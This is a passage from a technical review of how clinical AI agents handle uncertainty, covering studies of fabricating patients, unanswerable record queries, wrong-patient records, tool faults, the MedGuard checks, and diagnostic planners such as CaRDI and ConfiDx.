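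An agent can gather more of the relevant facts than another and still be right less often. With cooperative patients, DeepSeek V3.2 drew out 83% of the relevant facts and was right in 74% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro drew out 73% and was right in 91%.

Simulated patients may still be easier to question than real ones. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which models were right 94.9% of the time on their own, but accuracy was 34.5% when real people consulted them. Those models are now old too, and nobody has shown how much of that loss remains with current ones.

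### What patients make up

False information did much more damage than missing information.

| Model | Cooperative patient | Patient withholds facts | Patient fabricates | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 28.2% |
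| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% | 30.6% |

The last column shows the pair of behaviors that lowered each model's score most. Every pair combined fabrication with withholding, incoherent speech or denial of the illness. These pairs lowered scores by 38.8 to 54.1 points, which Luo and colleagues report as the worst cases. Fabrication alone reduced them by 18.8 to 30.6 points.

When patients fabricated information, the share of relevant true facts the models obtained fell by only 6 percentage points compared with cooperative patients, a smaller drop than when patients withheld information. The models did worse because they drew different conclusions from the true facts once false ones were mixed in.

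The chest pain example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose the probability of acute coronary syndrome is 0.15 before the agent asks about effort. If the man says nothing about effort, the probability stays at 0.15, and the agent can still tell that it hasn't asked. If he instead falsely claims that an antacid took the pain away, and the agent considers such relief three times as likely without the syndrome as with it, the probability drops to about 0.06. The agent is now more certain and has less reason to ask another question. Even an uncertainty estimate computed perfectly from what the agent heard would fall.

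When patients both withheld and fabricated information, average accuracy was 40%, lower than the roughly 49% expected if the two effects were independent. The two reinforced each other in the vertigo case, which all five models diagnosed correctly when the patient only withheld facts or only fabricated them. When the patient did both, exaggerating how long the episode had lasted and no longer volunteering the true duration, four of the five models diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The fifth, Qwen 3.5 Plus, got it right because it asked whether the vertigo began when the patient changed head position.

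A routine question also helped in a case of neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs. The patient invented a headache and neck pain, which together with a real fever suggested meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medication, learned that the patient had taken the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the correct diagnosis. A fixed list of questions can therefore catch some falsehoods even when they don't make the agent uncertain.

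Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best with cooperative patients, but its performance dropped the most when patients fabricated information, and it fell behind GPT-5.4. This suggests that greater diagnostic skill does not by itself make a model resistant to false information. Models released since then may do better.

How much this matters in a clinic depends on how often patients fabricate. The results above are for patients who fabricated persistently, whereas occasional contradictions lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points. In surveys cited by Luo and colleagues, 60% to 81% of patients said they had withheld relevant information from clinicians, so withholding may cause more errors overall than fabrication, even though it does less harm in each case. Luo and colleagues used one model to play every patient. They also did not report how confident the doctors were, so the results can't show whether confidence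 fell when patients fabricated.

### Questions that the record cannot answer

A clinician's question can assume something that the record doesn't support, even when the record is accurate. In an example from *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), someone asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The record shows a 10-unit dose at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00, and the patient received no insulin after that. An agent would be wrong to answer "10 units", even though that dose is in the record.

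Qiao and colleagues built a test of 1,008 pairs of such questions on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the database that MIRA's cases also came from. The agent searches the database with its own code. It can answer one question in each pair from the records. It should decline the other because a record doesn't exist, a value is missing or contradicts the question, or the records don't fit together as the question requires.

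| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |

Across seven commercial and large open models, average success was 62.2% on answerable questions and 37.9% on unanswerable ones. A refusal counted as a success only if the agent's searches showed what was missing, so the 62% of failures on unanswerable questions can include refusals without that evidence, not only made-up answers.

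Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did about equally well on answerable questions but scored 21 points apart on unanswerable ones. Retrieving records and noticing that they don't fit the question are therefore at least partly separate skills. Instructions to check the evidence changed success on unanswerable questions by −0.5 to +6.1 points.

Training had a far larger effect. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, went from 5.9% to 62.6% on unanswerable questions after training that rewarded correct answers and justified refusals. It then scored above every untrained model in the test, although it had practiced on the same kind of question. The result supports a narrower form of the objection that better models will make built-in uncertainty handling unnecessary. Better models may well learn to recognize missing evidence, but probably only if someone trains them to.

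### The wrong patient's record

Klang and colleagues tested whether agents notice that a record belongs to someone else. In *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, an agent received ten emergency visits by one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes into the patient's record. It could enter "UNKNOWN" if unsure. The researchers altered one visit in each batch by replacing its whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the record number or shifting the patient's age.

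Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total. GPT-4.1 entered "UNKNOWN" for 17.4% of the swapped headers and detected none of the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of the swapped headers and fewer than 1% of the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. All three models are now old.

The agents could express doubt but rarely did, so a confidence threshold would probably not have helped. A line of code comparing two record numbers would have caught every changed digit. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, draws the same conclusion and calls for fixed checks on patient identifiers before an agent acts.

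### Different orders for the same patient

An agent can also produce different orders when nothing about the patient has changed. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran agents five times with identical inputs on each of 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated record system. The tasks could involve recording a measurement, ordering a test, prescribing a drug or referring the patient.

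The tests used two small open models in compressed form. With a setting that allows some randomness in word choice, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 it changed a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. With almost no randomness, orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks, and none of the differences affected the clinical content.

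In 22 of the 43 tasks, the orders differed across the five runs but the benchmark verdict was the same each time, nearly always "fail". Llama passed only 18% of its runs, and no model passed a task all five times while changing its orders. The experiment therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways from run to run, not that a competent agent would vary its orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their rates should not be generalized.

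A confidence score based on agreement between runs would have revealed Llama's instability in this study, but only if it compared the orders themselves. A hospital would also have to hold the orders back until all the runs had finished, or the patient could receive five orders.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found a second problem in the benchmark itself. MedAgentBench never sends an agent's orders to its record server, and it reports success for any order it can read. When the researchers sent the same order to the real server at two addresses that agents had used, the server accepted one and refused the other. The benchmark reports success for both, so an agent has no reason to doubt the refused order.

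### When tools fail

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, studied what agents do when the record system itself misbehaves. They adapted the MedAgentBench tasks so that orders actually reach the record, and then introduced six kinds of fault:

- The system no longer accepts a search term, although its documentation lists the new one.
- It returns a temporary error.
- It returns an outdated value.
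- It returns another patient's data.
- It returns a preliminary value that conflicts with the final one.
- It times out after an order, so the agent doesn't know whether the order went through.

A run counted as a safe success if the agent gave the right answer, made every required change to the record and made no forbidden one. The researchers tested eight small open models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. On tasks that a model had solved when there were no faults, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults, depending on the model.

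The timeout is the clearest case of uncertainty that no model can resolve by reasoning. The order had gone through in half of the timeout runs, but the agent received the same message in all of them. Repeating the order may duplicate it, while moving on may leave the patient without it. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B repeat failed calls automatically, it created duplicates in 51 of the 60 runs in which the first order had gone through.

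### MedGuard's checks

MedGuard is a program that sits between the agent and the record system. When the agent reads a value, MedGuard fetches it again from the authoritative source and collects every page of the results. It then checks for the right patient and test, and discards preliminary values. It also retries failed reads and corrects outdated search terms.

Before the agent places an order, MedGuard looks up equivalent orders already in the record. If the order times out, it checks the record again. If exactly one new order has appeared, the first attempt worked, so MedGuard does not repeat it. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more. If several have appeared, it treats the outcome as unresolved. This prevented duplicates in all 60 timeout runs per model in which the order had gone through.

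On tasks that each model could solve without faults, MedGuard raised safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 points. Its effect on the safety of the record was less consistent. The table shows five of the models and includes the tasks they couldn't solve even without faults.

| Model | Safe success with faults | With MedGuard | Runs that left an unsafe record (of 202) | With MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
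| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

An unsafe record contains a forbidden change, such as a duplicate, a wrong order or an entry for the wrong patient. Unsafe records became more common for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. MedGuard checks whether an order went through, but not whether the patient needed it. An agent that used to get stuck on an error may now get far enough to place a wrong order. This would explain the increase for the two weakest models, but it fits less well for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, which was the strongest model on tasks without faults.

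Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the agents could do the checking themselves. One version of each agent received a checklist covering patient identity, evidence and the outcome of orders. Another received the raw evidence that MedGuard uses, but not MedGuard's decisions.

| Model | No help | Checklist | Raw evidence | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
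| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

The agents gained much more from a finished decision than from the evidence behind it, as Hauke and colleagues found with flags for X-ray findings. MedGuard showed no clear advantage over the checklist for a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, or for any of the four on a separate set of 100 questions that only required reading records. All these models are small, and a frontier model might make better use of the checklist.

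MedGuard can also fail, because its rule for timeouts relies on new orders appearing in the record at once and on nobody else writing to the record. Busy hospitals have both delays and several people working on one record. When the researchers delayed the appearance of an order that had gone through, MedGuard found nothing and sent the order again, so all four models failed in all 60 runs. When a second program placed an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in half of the runs with MedGuard and in 3 of 120 without it.

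In another set of tasks, adding MedGuard to Qwen3.5-9B cut unsafe records from 12 to 0 in 435 runs, but it also cut successes from 481 to 297 in 732 runs. A hospital that counted only unsafe records would have missed the drop in successes. MedGuard had replaced the system's detailed error messages with a general one that didn't show the agent what was wrong with its request, so the agent never placed the order.

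### What could have caught each failure

The three positions would each place a safeguard at a different point, and which placement helps depends on the failure. Few of these studies recorded the agents' confidence, so the first two columns of the table are largely inferences from how each failure arises.

| Failure | Score on the final answer | Estimate during the run | Check on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
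| The patient withholds a symptom | Could send the case to a clinician | Could prompt another question | Only if the record mentions the symptom |
| The patient invents a symptom | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the account contradicts itself | Possible, if a test or the record contradicts it |
| The record doesn't support the question | Possible | Could prompt another search | Yes, if a rule covers the condition |
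| The data belong to another patient | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Orders vary between runs | Only if several runs are compared | Possible just before the order | Only if an order is invalid |
| An order times out | Too late | Could prompt the agent to look it up | Yes, if the record updates at once |
| The records are right but the diagnosis is wrong | Possible | Possible | No |

A confidence score given only at the end is least useful when the agent has already acted. A duplicate order, for example, is already in the record by the time the score is available. The score also works poorly when false information has made the agent more certain. It is most useful when symptoms have been withheld or the diagnosis is difficult, because a clinician can still take over.

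Data checks work best on faults that someone can describe in advance, but they can also help a program that reviews an agent's work afterwards. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into 416 recorded runs from MedAgentBench and asked six open models to find them. The models were more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve them overall and made them worse at spotting misreported values. The models and a rule-based checker that had the full patient record together caught 97% of the errors. A hospital would also need to know how many correct runs this combination flags, but the result suggests that a confidence layer like Sentinel should have access to the patient's record as well as the agent's log.

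*PhysicianBench* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved the right records for a patient with secondary adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency that originates outside the adrenal glands. The agent noticed a raised level of the hormone renin, confidently changed the diagnosis to Addison's disease, in which the glands themselves fail, and recommended a drug that the patient did not need. Checking the data would not have caught the error, because every value was genuine and belonged to the right patient. Catching it would have required the agent, a second model or a physician to doubt the diagnosis itself.

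The objection that better models will solve the problem is strongest for errors of this last kind and for withheld symptoms, since a better diagnostician reasons more soundly and knows what to ask. With timeouts and mixed-up records, even a better model has to look something up to know the answer. It may learn to do so every time without being told. Until someone shows that it does, a hospital can compare the two record numbers on every order, however good the model is, because the check takes little computation.

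## Whether planning and training with uncertainty improve diagnosis

An agent that suspects a patient has left something out can ask another question, but it has to choose which one and decide when to stop. Some researchers give the agent a planner that works out how useful each question would be. Others train the language model to recognize when there is not enough evidence for a diagnosis. One planner reached 96% accuracy on synthetic patients, though most of its lead over other planners probably comes from the patient statistics it uses.

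### The most informative question

Suppose an agent gives the man with chest pain a probability of 0.6 for reflux, 0.3 for gastritis and 0.1 for acute coronary syndrome. The entropy of these probabilities is 1.30 bits. For each question or test, the agent can calculate how far the entropy should fall on average:

gain = H(now) − Σ p(answer) × H(after that answer)

This is the expected information gain. To calculate it, the agent needs to know how likely each answer is for each disease.

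A perfect test for gastritis has a 0.3 probability of coming back positive, and a positive result settles the diagnosis. A negative result raises the probability of reflux to 0.86 and of acute coronary syndrome to 0.14, leaving 0.59 bits of entropy. On average, the test reduces entropy by 0.88 bits, to 0.41. A perfect test for acute coronary syndrome gains only 0.47 bits, because it will probably be negative and leave the agent undecided between reflux and gastritis. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore chooses the gastritis test.

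Information gain doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Suppose missing acute coronary syndrome has a loss of 20 and any other wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1. Without a test, diagnosing acute coronary syndrome gives the agent the lowest expected loss, 0.9. Diagnosing reflux would give an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.3.

| Perfect test for | Information gain | Expected loss after the test |
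|---|---|---|
| Gastritis | 0.88 bits | 0.6 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.47 bits | 0.3 |

If the gastritis test is negative, which has a probability of 0.7, the agent still has to treat the man as a heart patient. That is wrong in 86% of these cases, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.6. If the test for acute coronary syndrome is negative, which has a probability of 0.9, the agent can diagnose reflux. That is wrong in a third of these cases, but each error has a penalty of only 1, so the expected penalty is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3.

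If every error carried a loss of 1, the gastritis test would be better, with an expected loss of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The two tests have the same expected loss when missing acute coronary syndrome carries a loss of 3. Reducing uncertainty is therefore a reasonable aim when all mistakes are about equally bad, but in a case like this one it leads the agent to the wrong test.

### How CaRDI plans an interview

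CaRDI, the planner that Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, is designed to lower the expected loss from the final diagnosis instead of the entropy. They tested it mainly on DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases. The agent starts with the patient's age, sex and one positive finding, and can ask up to ten questions.

CaRDI keeps two sets of probabilities. The diagnostic belief is the chance that each disease is the main diagnosis. The safety belief measures how strongly each disease belongs on the list of alternatives a doctor should keep in mind. Both come from counts over 100,000 training patients. For example, a patient whose main diagnosis is reflux adds 1 to the diagnostic count for reflux. If the patient's reference list gives reflux 0.6 and acute coronary syndrome 0.4, the patient also adds those amounts to the safety counts for the two diseases.

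The language model affects only the starting diagnostic belief, by scoring the names of the 49 diseases. CaRDI raises the statistical estimate to the power 0.98 and the language model's estimate to the power 0.02, then multiplies them. If the language model assigns one disease 100 times the probability of another, the ratio of their combined estimates changes by only about 10%.

After each answer, CaRDI updates both beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each disease's probability by how often patients with that disease give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 80% of patients with acute coronary syndrome have pain on effort, compared with 10% of those with reflux or gastritis. If acute coronary syndrome starts at 0.1 and the other two at 0.6 and 0.3, a "yes" changes these to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03, which rescale to 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. The method assumes that findings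 are independent among patients with the same disease. If breathlessness and pain on effort usually occur together, CaRDI still counts them as independent evidence and becomes too certain.

The planner then draws up a protected list of the leading diagnosis and every disease whose safety belief exceeds a threshold. Zhou and colleagues used 441 held-out patients to set the threshold for each turn so that the safety list left out, on average, no more than about 5% of the reference weight.

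The loss has two parts:

loss = 0.5 × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (share of the reference list that the protected list omits)

Severe diseases count double in the omitted share, a mild adjustment compared with the 20 to 1 weighting above. If the reference list has reflux at 0.6, gastritis at 0.3 and acute coronary syndrome at 0.1, omitting acute coronary syndrome counts as omitting 18% of the list, and omitting gastritis counts as 27%. The penalty for a wrong leading diagnosis is 0.5 whether or not the disease is severe.

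The true diagnosis isn't available during an interview, so CaRDI estimates the loss from its two beliefs and adds a margin from conformal prediction. To set the margin, the researchers ran interviews on another 441 patients and recorded how far the real loss exceeded the estimate at each turn. The margin is the 398th smallest of these differences if it is positive. At any fixed turn, the real loss is at most the estimate plus the margin for at least 90% of patients.

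Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't cover an agent that chooses its questions and decides when to stop, because the calibration interviews used random questions. Still, in the test, the real loss exceeded the bound, which includes the margin, in only 6.9% of cases, compared with 37% for the estimate alone.

Finally, a tree search compares stopping now with asking more. It evaluates up to eight questions, simulates the possible answers two steps ahead and applies a penalty of 0.02 per question. CaRDI asks more only if the expected drop in the bound on the loss exceeds the total penalty. Otherwise it stops and reports the leading diagnosis and the protected list.

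Other planners aim to reduce uncertainty. In *MediQ* (2024), the model answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise asks a follow-up question. Uncertainty of Thoughts simulates future answers to choose questions that should leave less uncertainty. BED-LLM chooses the question with the highest expected information gain. C-IP measures uncertainty using conformal sets of answers, and ACTMED chooses questions that should shift the disease probabilities the most. None of these aims accounts for how dangerous the remaining diseases are.

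### Results on synthetic patients

Zhou and colleagues adapted most of these planners to DDXPlus and ran them on the same 490 test patients. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model. The last column covers the 115 patients whose main disease was severe.

| Method | Accuracy | Questions | Loss | Wrong diagnoses in severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 33% | 0 | 0.538 | 67% |
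| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 65% | 5.4 | 0.480 | 30% |
| C-IP | 72% | 4.1 | 0.435 | 26% |
| ACTMED | 85% | 6.2 | 0.397 | 21% |
| BED-LLM | 87% | 4.0 | 0.442 | 9% |
| CaRDI | 96% | 3.6 | 0.059 | 3% |

CaRDI is 9 percentage points more accurate than BED-LLM (95% interval 6.3 to 11.8), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its loss is 85% lower than ACTMED's, but this larger lead is less impressive because CaRDI lists 15.2 diagnoses on average, compared with ACTMED's 3.8, and a longer list omits fewer diseases. When every method is limited to three diagnoses, CaRDI's loss is only about 13% lower than ACTMED's. Even when listing an average of 15 of the 49 diseases, CaRDI missed at least one of the severe diseases on the reference list in 30% of cases.

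The researchers also removed one component at a time.

| Version of CaRDI | Accuracy | Questions | Loss | Lists that omit a severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.4% | 3.6 | 0.059 | 30% |
| Without the safety belief | 95.4% | 3.4 | 0.177 | 49% |
| Planning by entropy instead of risk | 96.6% | 4.0 | 0.075 | 39% |
| Without the conformal margin | 96.1% | 3.3 | 0.073 | 36% |
| Without joint planning of questions and stopping | 95.9% | 3.6 | 0.069 | 34% |

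The safety belief has the largest effect on the loss, which it lowers by putting better alternative diagnoses on the list. Planning by risk instead of entropy lowers the loss by about a fifth and the average number of questions per patient by a third of a question, but it doesn't make the leading diagnosis more accurate.

When the agent could ask only one question, risk-based planning was 3 percentage points more accurate than entropy-based planning on 980 other patients, although both left almost the same uncertainty on average. The gain was 6.8 points for patients whose cases were most uncertain at the start. In one example, a patient with viral pharyngitis reported a cough. The entropy planner asked about pain, which reduced its uncertainty, but it ranked a general upper respiratory infection first. The risk planner got the diagnosis right after asking about sweating, even though the answer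 very slightly increased its uncertainty. Risk-based planning might therefore help more than the final accuracy figures show when a clinic has time for only one or two questions.

Doubling the weight for severe diseases had little effect. Compared with equal weights, it reduced the loss from severe omissions by 8.5%, but the interval around this reduction almost reached zero. Total loss and accuracy did not clearly change. Weights closer to the 20 to 1 in the chest pain example might do more, but Zhou and colleagues did not report testing them.

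### What the planner owes to its statistics

Every version of CaRDI in the second table scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, including the one that plans by entropy. Risk-based planning therefore can't explain the 9-point lead over BED-LLM. All the versions share the statistical model fitted to 100,000 patients, so that model is the most likely source of the lead.

Changing the language model made hardly any difference. CaRDI scored 96.1% with Qwen3-4B, 96.7% with Mistral-7B and 96.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, which is consistent with the language model's weight of 0.02 in the starting belief. The adapted BED-LLM scored 87.35% with all three, so it doesn't seem to depend much on the language model either. Zhou and colleagues did not report results for CaRDI without a language model, but it would probably have done about as well on DDXPlus.

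The synthetic data also suit this approach. The training and test patients come from the same generator, so counts from one group predict the other very well. A hospital would have to estimate how often patients with each disease report each symptom from records where most of the questions were never asked. DDXPlus also returns the recorded finding whenever the agent asks for it, whereas a hospital would meet patients like the man who blames his breathlessness on being unfit.

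CaRDI is nevertheless a good example of built-in uncertainty handling, since it uses its estimate of risk to choose each question and decide when to stop. But nearly all of that estimate comes from outside the language model, in line with the third position. The results show that planning works well with accurate disease probabilities, but not that a language model can supply them.

### Planning without disease counts

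Zhou and colleagues also tested CaRDI on *MediQ*, which has no table of symptom frequencies. The agent sees part of a case and a question with four possible answers, for example about the best next step in treatment. It can request up to ten further facts from a prepared list. After each fact, Llama-3.1-8B assigns a probability to each answer based on all the information so far. The planner has learned from earlier cases how different types of question tend to change these probabilities, and uses this to choose the next question.

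CaRDI answered 66.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.5% for Uncertainty of Thoughts, and each method asked roughly six follow-up questions. CaRDI's lead was over 30 points on DDXPlus but only 3.4 points here, where both methods rely on a language model for their probabilities. Zhou and colleagues report that CaRDI closed more than half of the gap to a model given the full case. That model therefore scores only about 70% or less even with every fact, and better questions can't raise accuracy above that.

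The loss in this test counts only wrong answers, so the test also leaves out severity and the safety belief. *KnowGuard* (2025), which proposes a different method for deciding when to abstain, criticizes multiple-choice interviews of this kind because clinicians rarely have a list of possible answers. The four options also make planning easier, because the agent starts with a list that includes the right answer.

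*MediQ* found that GPT-4 and Llama-3 had trouble gathering the information they needed, and that better judgment of confidence improved the results. Its agent has separate modules for abstaining, asking and answering. *ALFA* (2025) used this design to test only the quality of the questions, replacing the module that writes them and leaving the other two unchanged. A comparable test of CaRDI would give all the planners the same disease probabilities, so that only the choice of questions differed.

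### Which test to order, and when to stop

*ActiveMedAgent* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies planning to images and laboratory results. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to choose the next piece of evidence or stop. The network's inputs are the evidence the agent already has, the cost of that evidence and the spread of the language model's stated probabilities over the diagnoses. During training, the reward for each step is the improvement in the reciprocal rank of the right diagnosis minus a charge for the test. For instance, moving the right diagnosis from fourth place to first raises its reciprocal rank from 0.25 to 1.

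This scoring depends only on the order of the diagnoses, so it doesn't require calibrated probabilities. With GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, accuracy on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 18.6% to 31.2%. Prompting the model to decide what to request was less reliable. In an eye disease case, the agent stopped after two sources of evidence, which cost $120, and made the right diagnosis, but the same model was wrong when it had all four sources, which cost $570.

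Ma and colleagues counted 175 cases in which the model was right with selected evidence but wrong with all the evidence, which they call information overload. That count needs to be compared with the number of cases in which the model was right only with all the evidence, since any imperfect model will make some errors under each condition.

The stopping rule in their main experiments is a more serious problem. It estimates how useful a test would be by giving the test's actual result to the language model and measuring how much the uncertainty falls. A clinic can't do this because it doesn't have the result until the test is done. An alternative that relies on the model's written reasons for wanting a test did worse, so the published results probably overstate what the agent would achieve with real patients.

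Low uncertainty can also be a poor reason to stop, as the false claim about the antacid showed. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore lets its agent finish only if the entropy of its diagnoses is low and it has opened a large enough share of the sections in the patient's record. Both requirements relax as the investigation goes on. The second might lead the agent to a test result that contradicts the patient. But it counts all sections equally, whether or not they are relevant, so an agent could meet it by reading about old fractures and vaccinations without opening the cardiology letters.

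### Teaching a model to notice missing evidence

ConfiDx changes the language model itself. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 hospital notes covering 12 diseases. The models learned to give a diagnosis for each note, explain it, mark it as uncertain if the evidence was insufficient, and identify what was missing. A diagnosis counted as uncertain if the note did not meet the relevant professional association's criteria.

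The researchers made half of the notes uncertain by having an automated system find the evidence for each diagnosis and then hiding some of it. Experts checked that this did not change the diagnosis. Gaps in real notes may look different, because a doctor who lacks a result often writes that it is pending, whereas the altered notes don't mention the hidden results at all.

Before training, the best of the four models recognized 5.7% of the uncertain notes. Afterwards, the four recognized 59% to 66%. The share of correct diagnoses rose by more than two thirds from around 20%.

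These recognition rates don't measure how often the models raised a false alarm, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues also report F1. Because half of the notes in each test were uncertain, we can calculate the false alarm rate from the two figures.

| Test notes | Uncertain notes flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same diseases | 59% to 66% | 20% to 25% |
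| Another hospital, mostly the same diseases | 50% | 25% |
| Same hospital, six new diseases | 47% | 42% |

For diseases in its training data, ConfiDx could tell incomplete notes from complete ones reasonably well, and this ability partly carried over to another hospital. For new diseases, it flagged incomplete notes only slightly more often than complete ones. Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe this performance as fairly robust because the untrained models recognized under 5% of the incomplete notes. But much of the improvement over those models comes from flagging more notes of both kinds. The ConfiDx models seem to have learned the criteria for particular diseases more than how to recognize missing evidence in general.

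In a smaller comparison, five commercial and large open models from 2024 and early 2025 received 20 published case reports, along with the diagnoses and the criteria. They judged 45% to 65% of the cases correctly, while the ConfiDx models judged 80% to 90% correctly. Each case accounts for 5 percentage points. Current models may do better.

The researchers then tested ConfiDx with clinicians on 200 notes about the six new diseases. The clinicians made a diagnosis, ConfiDx received it and gave its own assessment, and the clinicians reconsidered. In the group from hepatology and emergency medicine, recognition of uncertainty improved by 10.7% and explanations of it by 26.3%, but diagnostic accuracy did not improve substantially. The clinicians also got a second look at each note, which may account for part of the gains.

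ConfiDx was better at checking diagnoses than at making them. On their own, the trained models correctly diagnosed only 26% to 29% of notes about new diseases. When given the clinicians' diagnoses, ConfiDx agreed with 148 of the 162 correct ones and disagreed with 28 of the 38 wrong ones. The clinician was therefore wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where ConfiDx disagreed. ConfiDx might be useful as a second reader, even though it rarely seems to have led the clinicians to the right diagnosis.

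### Rewarding confidence

Reinforcement learning can train an agent's whole sequence of actions, including its searches. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train an agent that searches biomedical databases and summarizes what it finds, such as which genes are associated with survival in a type of cancer. One of the two databases contained measurements of genes and other molecules from 8,314 cancer patients, and the other belonged to the drug company Novo Nordisk. The agent ran on the language model Qwen2.5-14B and did not diagnose or treat anyone.

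The reward has three parts. The agent earns points for database queries and code that run without errors, and for the number of relevant, supported facts that another model, o4-mini, finds in its trajectory. The third part is confidence, measured as 1 divided by the perplexity of the summary. This equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the same confidence score that HetMedAgent's specialist models use.

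Such a confidence reward can't teach calibration, because a false statement that the model writes with certainty scores as well as a true one. It may still reduce fabrication if the model tends to be less sure of the things it makes up. In the best version, the bonus for confidence is largest when o4-mini finds about ten supported facts, which limits the reward for a short, safe summary.

| Agent | Correct claims, company database | Correct claims, cancer database |
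|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 63% |
| Trained without the confidence reward | 27% | 33% |
| Trained with a constant confidence reward | 64% | 65% |
| Trained with the adjusted reward, before filtering | 84% | 82% |
| Trained with the adjusted reward, after filtering | 90% | 94% |

The 27% may overstate the benefit of the confidence reward, because training without it left the agent much less accurate than before training. The other rewards give credit for supported facts but don't penalize unsupported ones, so they may have encouraged the agent to write more claims of every kind. A simple penalty for false claims might also have fixed this. The test used only 20 tasks per database, and o4-mini both judged the claims and supplied part of the reward. On 40 queries, the judge's scores correlated at 0.64 with human ratings.

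Training made the agent more accurate but barely improved the uncertainty score's ability to identify bad summaries. Stoisser and colleagues measure this ability with a ratio that is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. Before filtering, the ratio rose from 0.39 to 0.42 on the company database and from 0.37 to 0.38 on the cancer database.

In their experiment closest to a clinical one, Stoisser and colleagues had the agent predict how long cancer patients would survive. It put pairs of patients in the right order 32% of the time before training and 63% afterwards, while guessing would give 50%. Reversing the untrained agent's predictions would have given 68%, more than training achieved. The researchers explain that the untrained agent had focused on the wrong features from the literature instead of the data.

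A reward for calibration avoids reinforcing unfounded certainty. *MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the Brier score in training an agent that works with records, images and ECGs. The agent chooses tools partly by expected information gain minus cost. It refers a case to a human if its confidence is low, the evidence conflicts or it has run out of steps.

MedTRACE was more accurate than a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls (81.7% vs. 76.8%), and had a lower expected calibration error (0.065 vs. 0.121). Both used the same language model, tools and limit on calls. But MedTRACE also learned from labeled evidence and had a memory and a contradiction checker. These features could explain much of the difference, and the Brier score may have contributed little.

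### Built-in and added handling on the same agent

None of these studies clearly compares built-in uncertainty handling with handling added afterward on the same agent. The main MedTRACE results don't include a ReAct agent with temperature scaling, which might have narrowed the calibration gap with almost no extra computation. Zhou and colleagues compare two aims for the same planner, but both versions use uncertainty during the interview.

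Stoisser and colleagues come closest, with a filter applied after training. The agent performs each task five times, and the filter checks whether the summaries agree and whether the runs used the same tables. A table used in three of the five runs adds 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and one used in all five adds none. If the total uncertainty is too high, the agent abstains. At the setting that produced the 90% in this report's table, the agent answered 70% of the tasks. An added filter can therefore improve an agent that was already trained with uncertainty.

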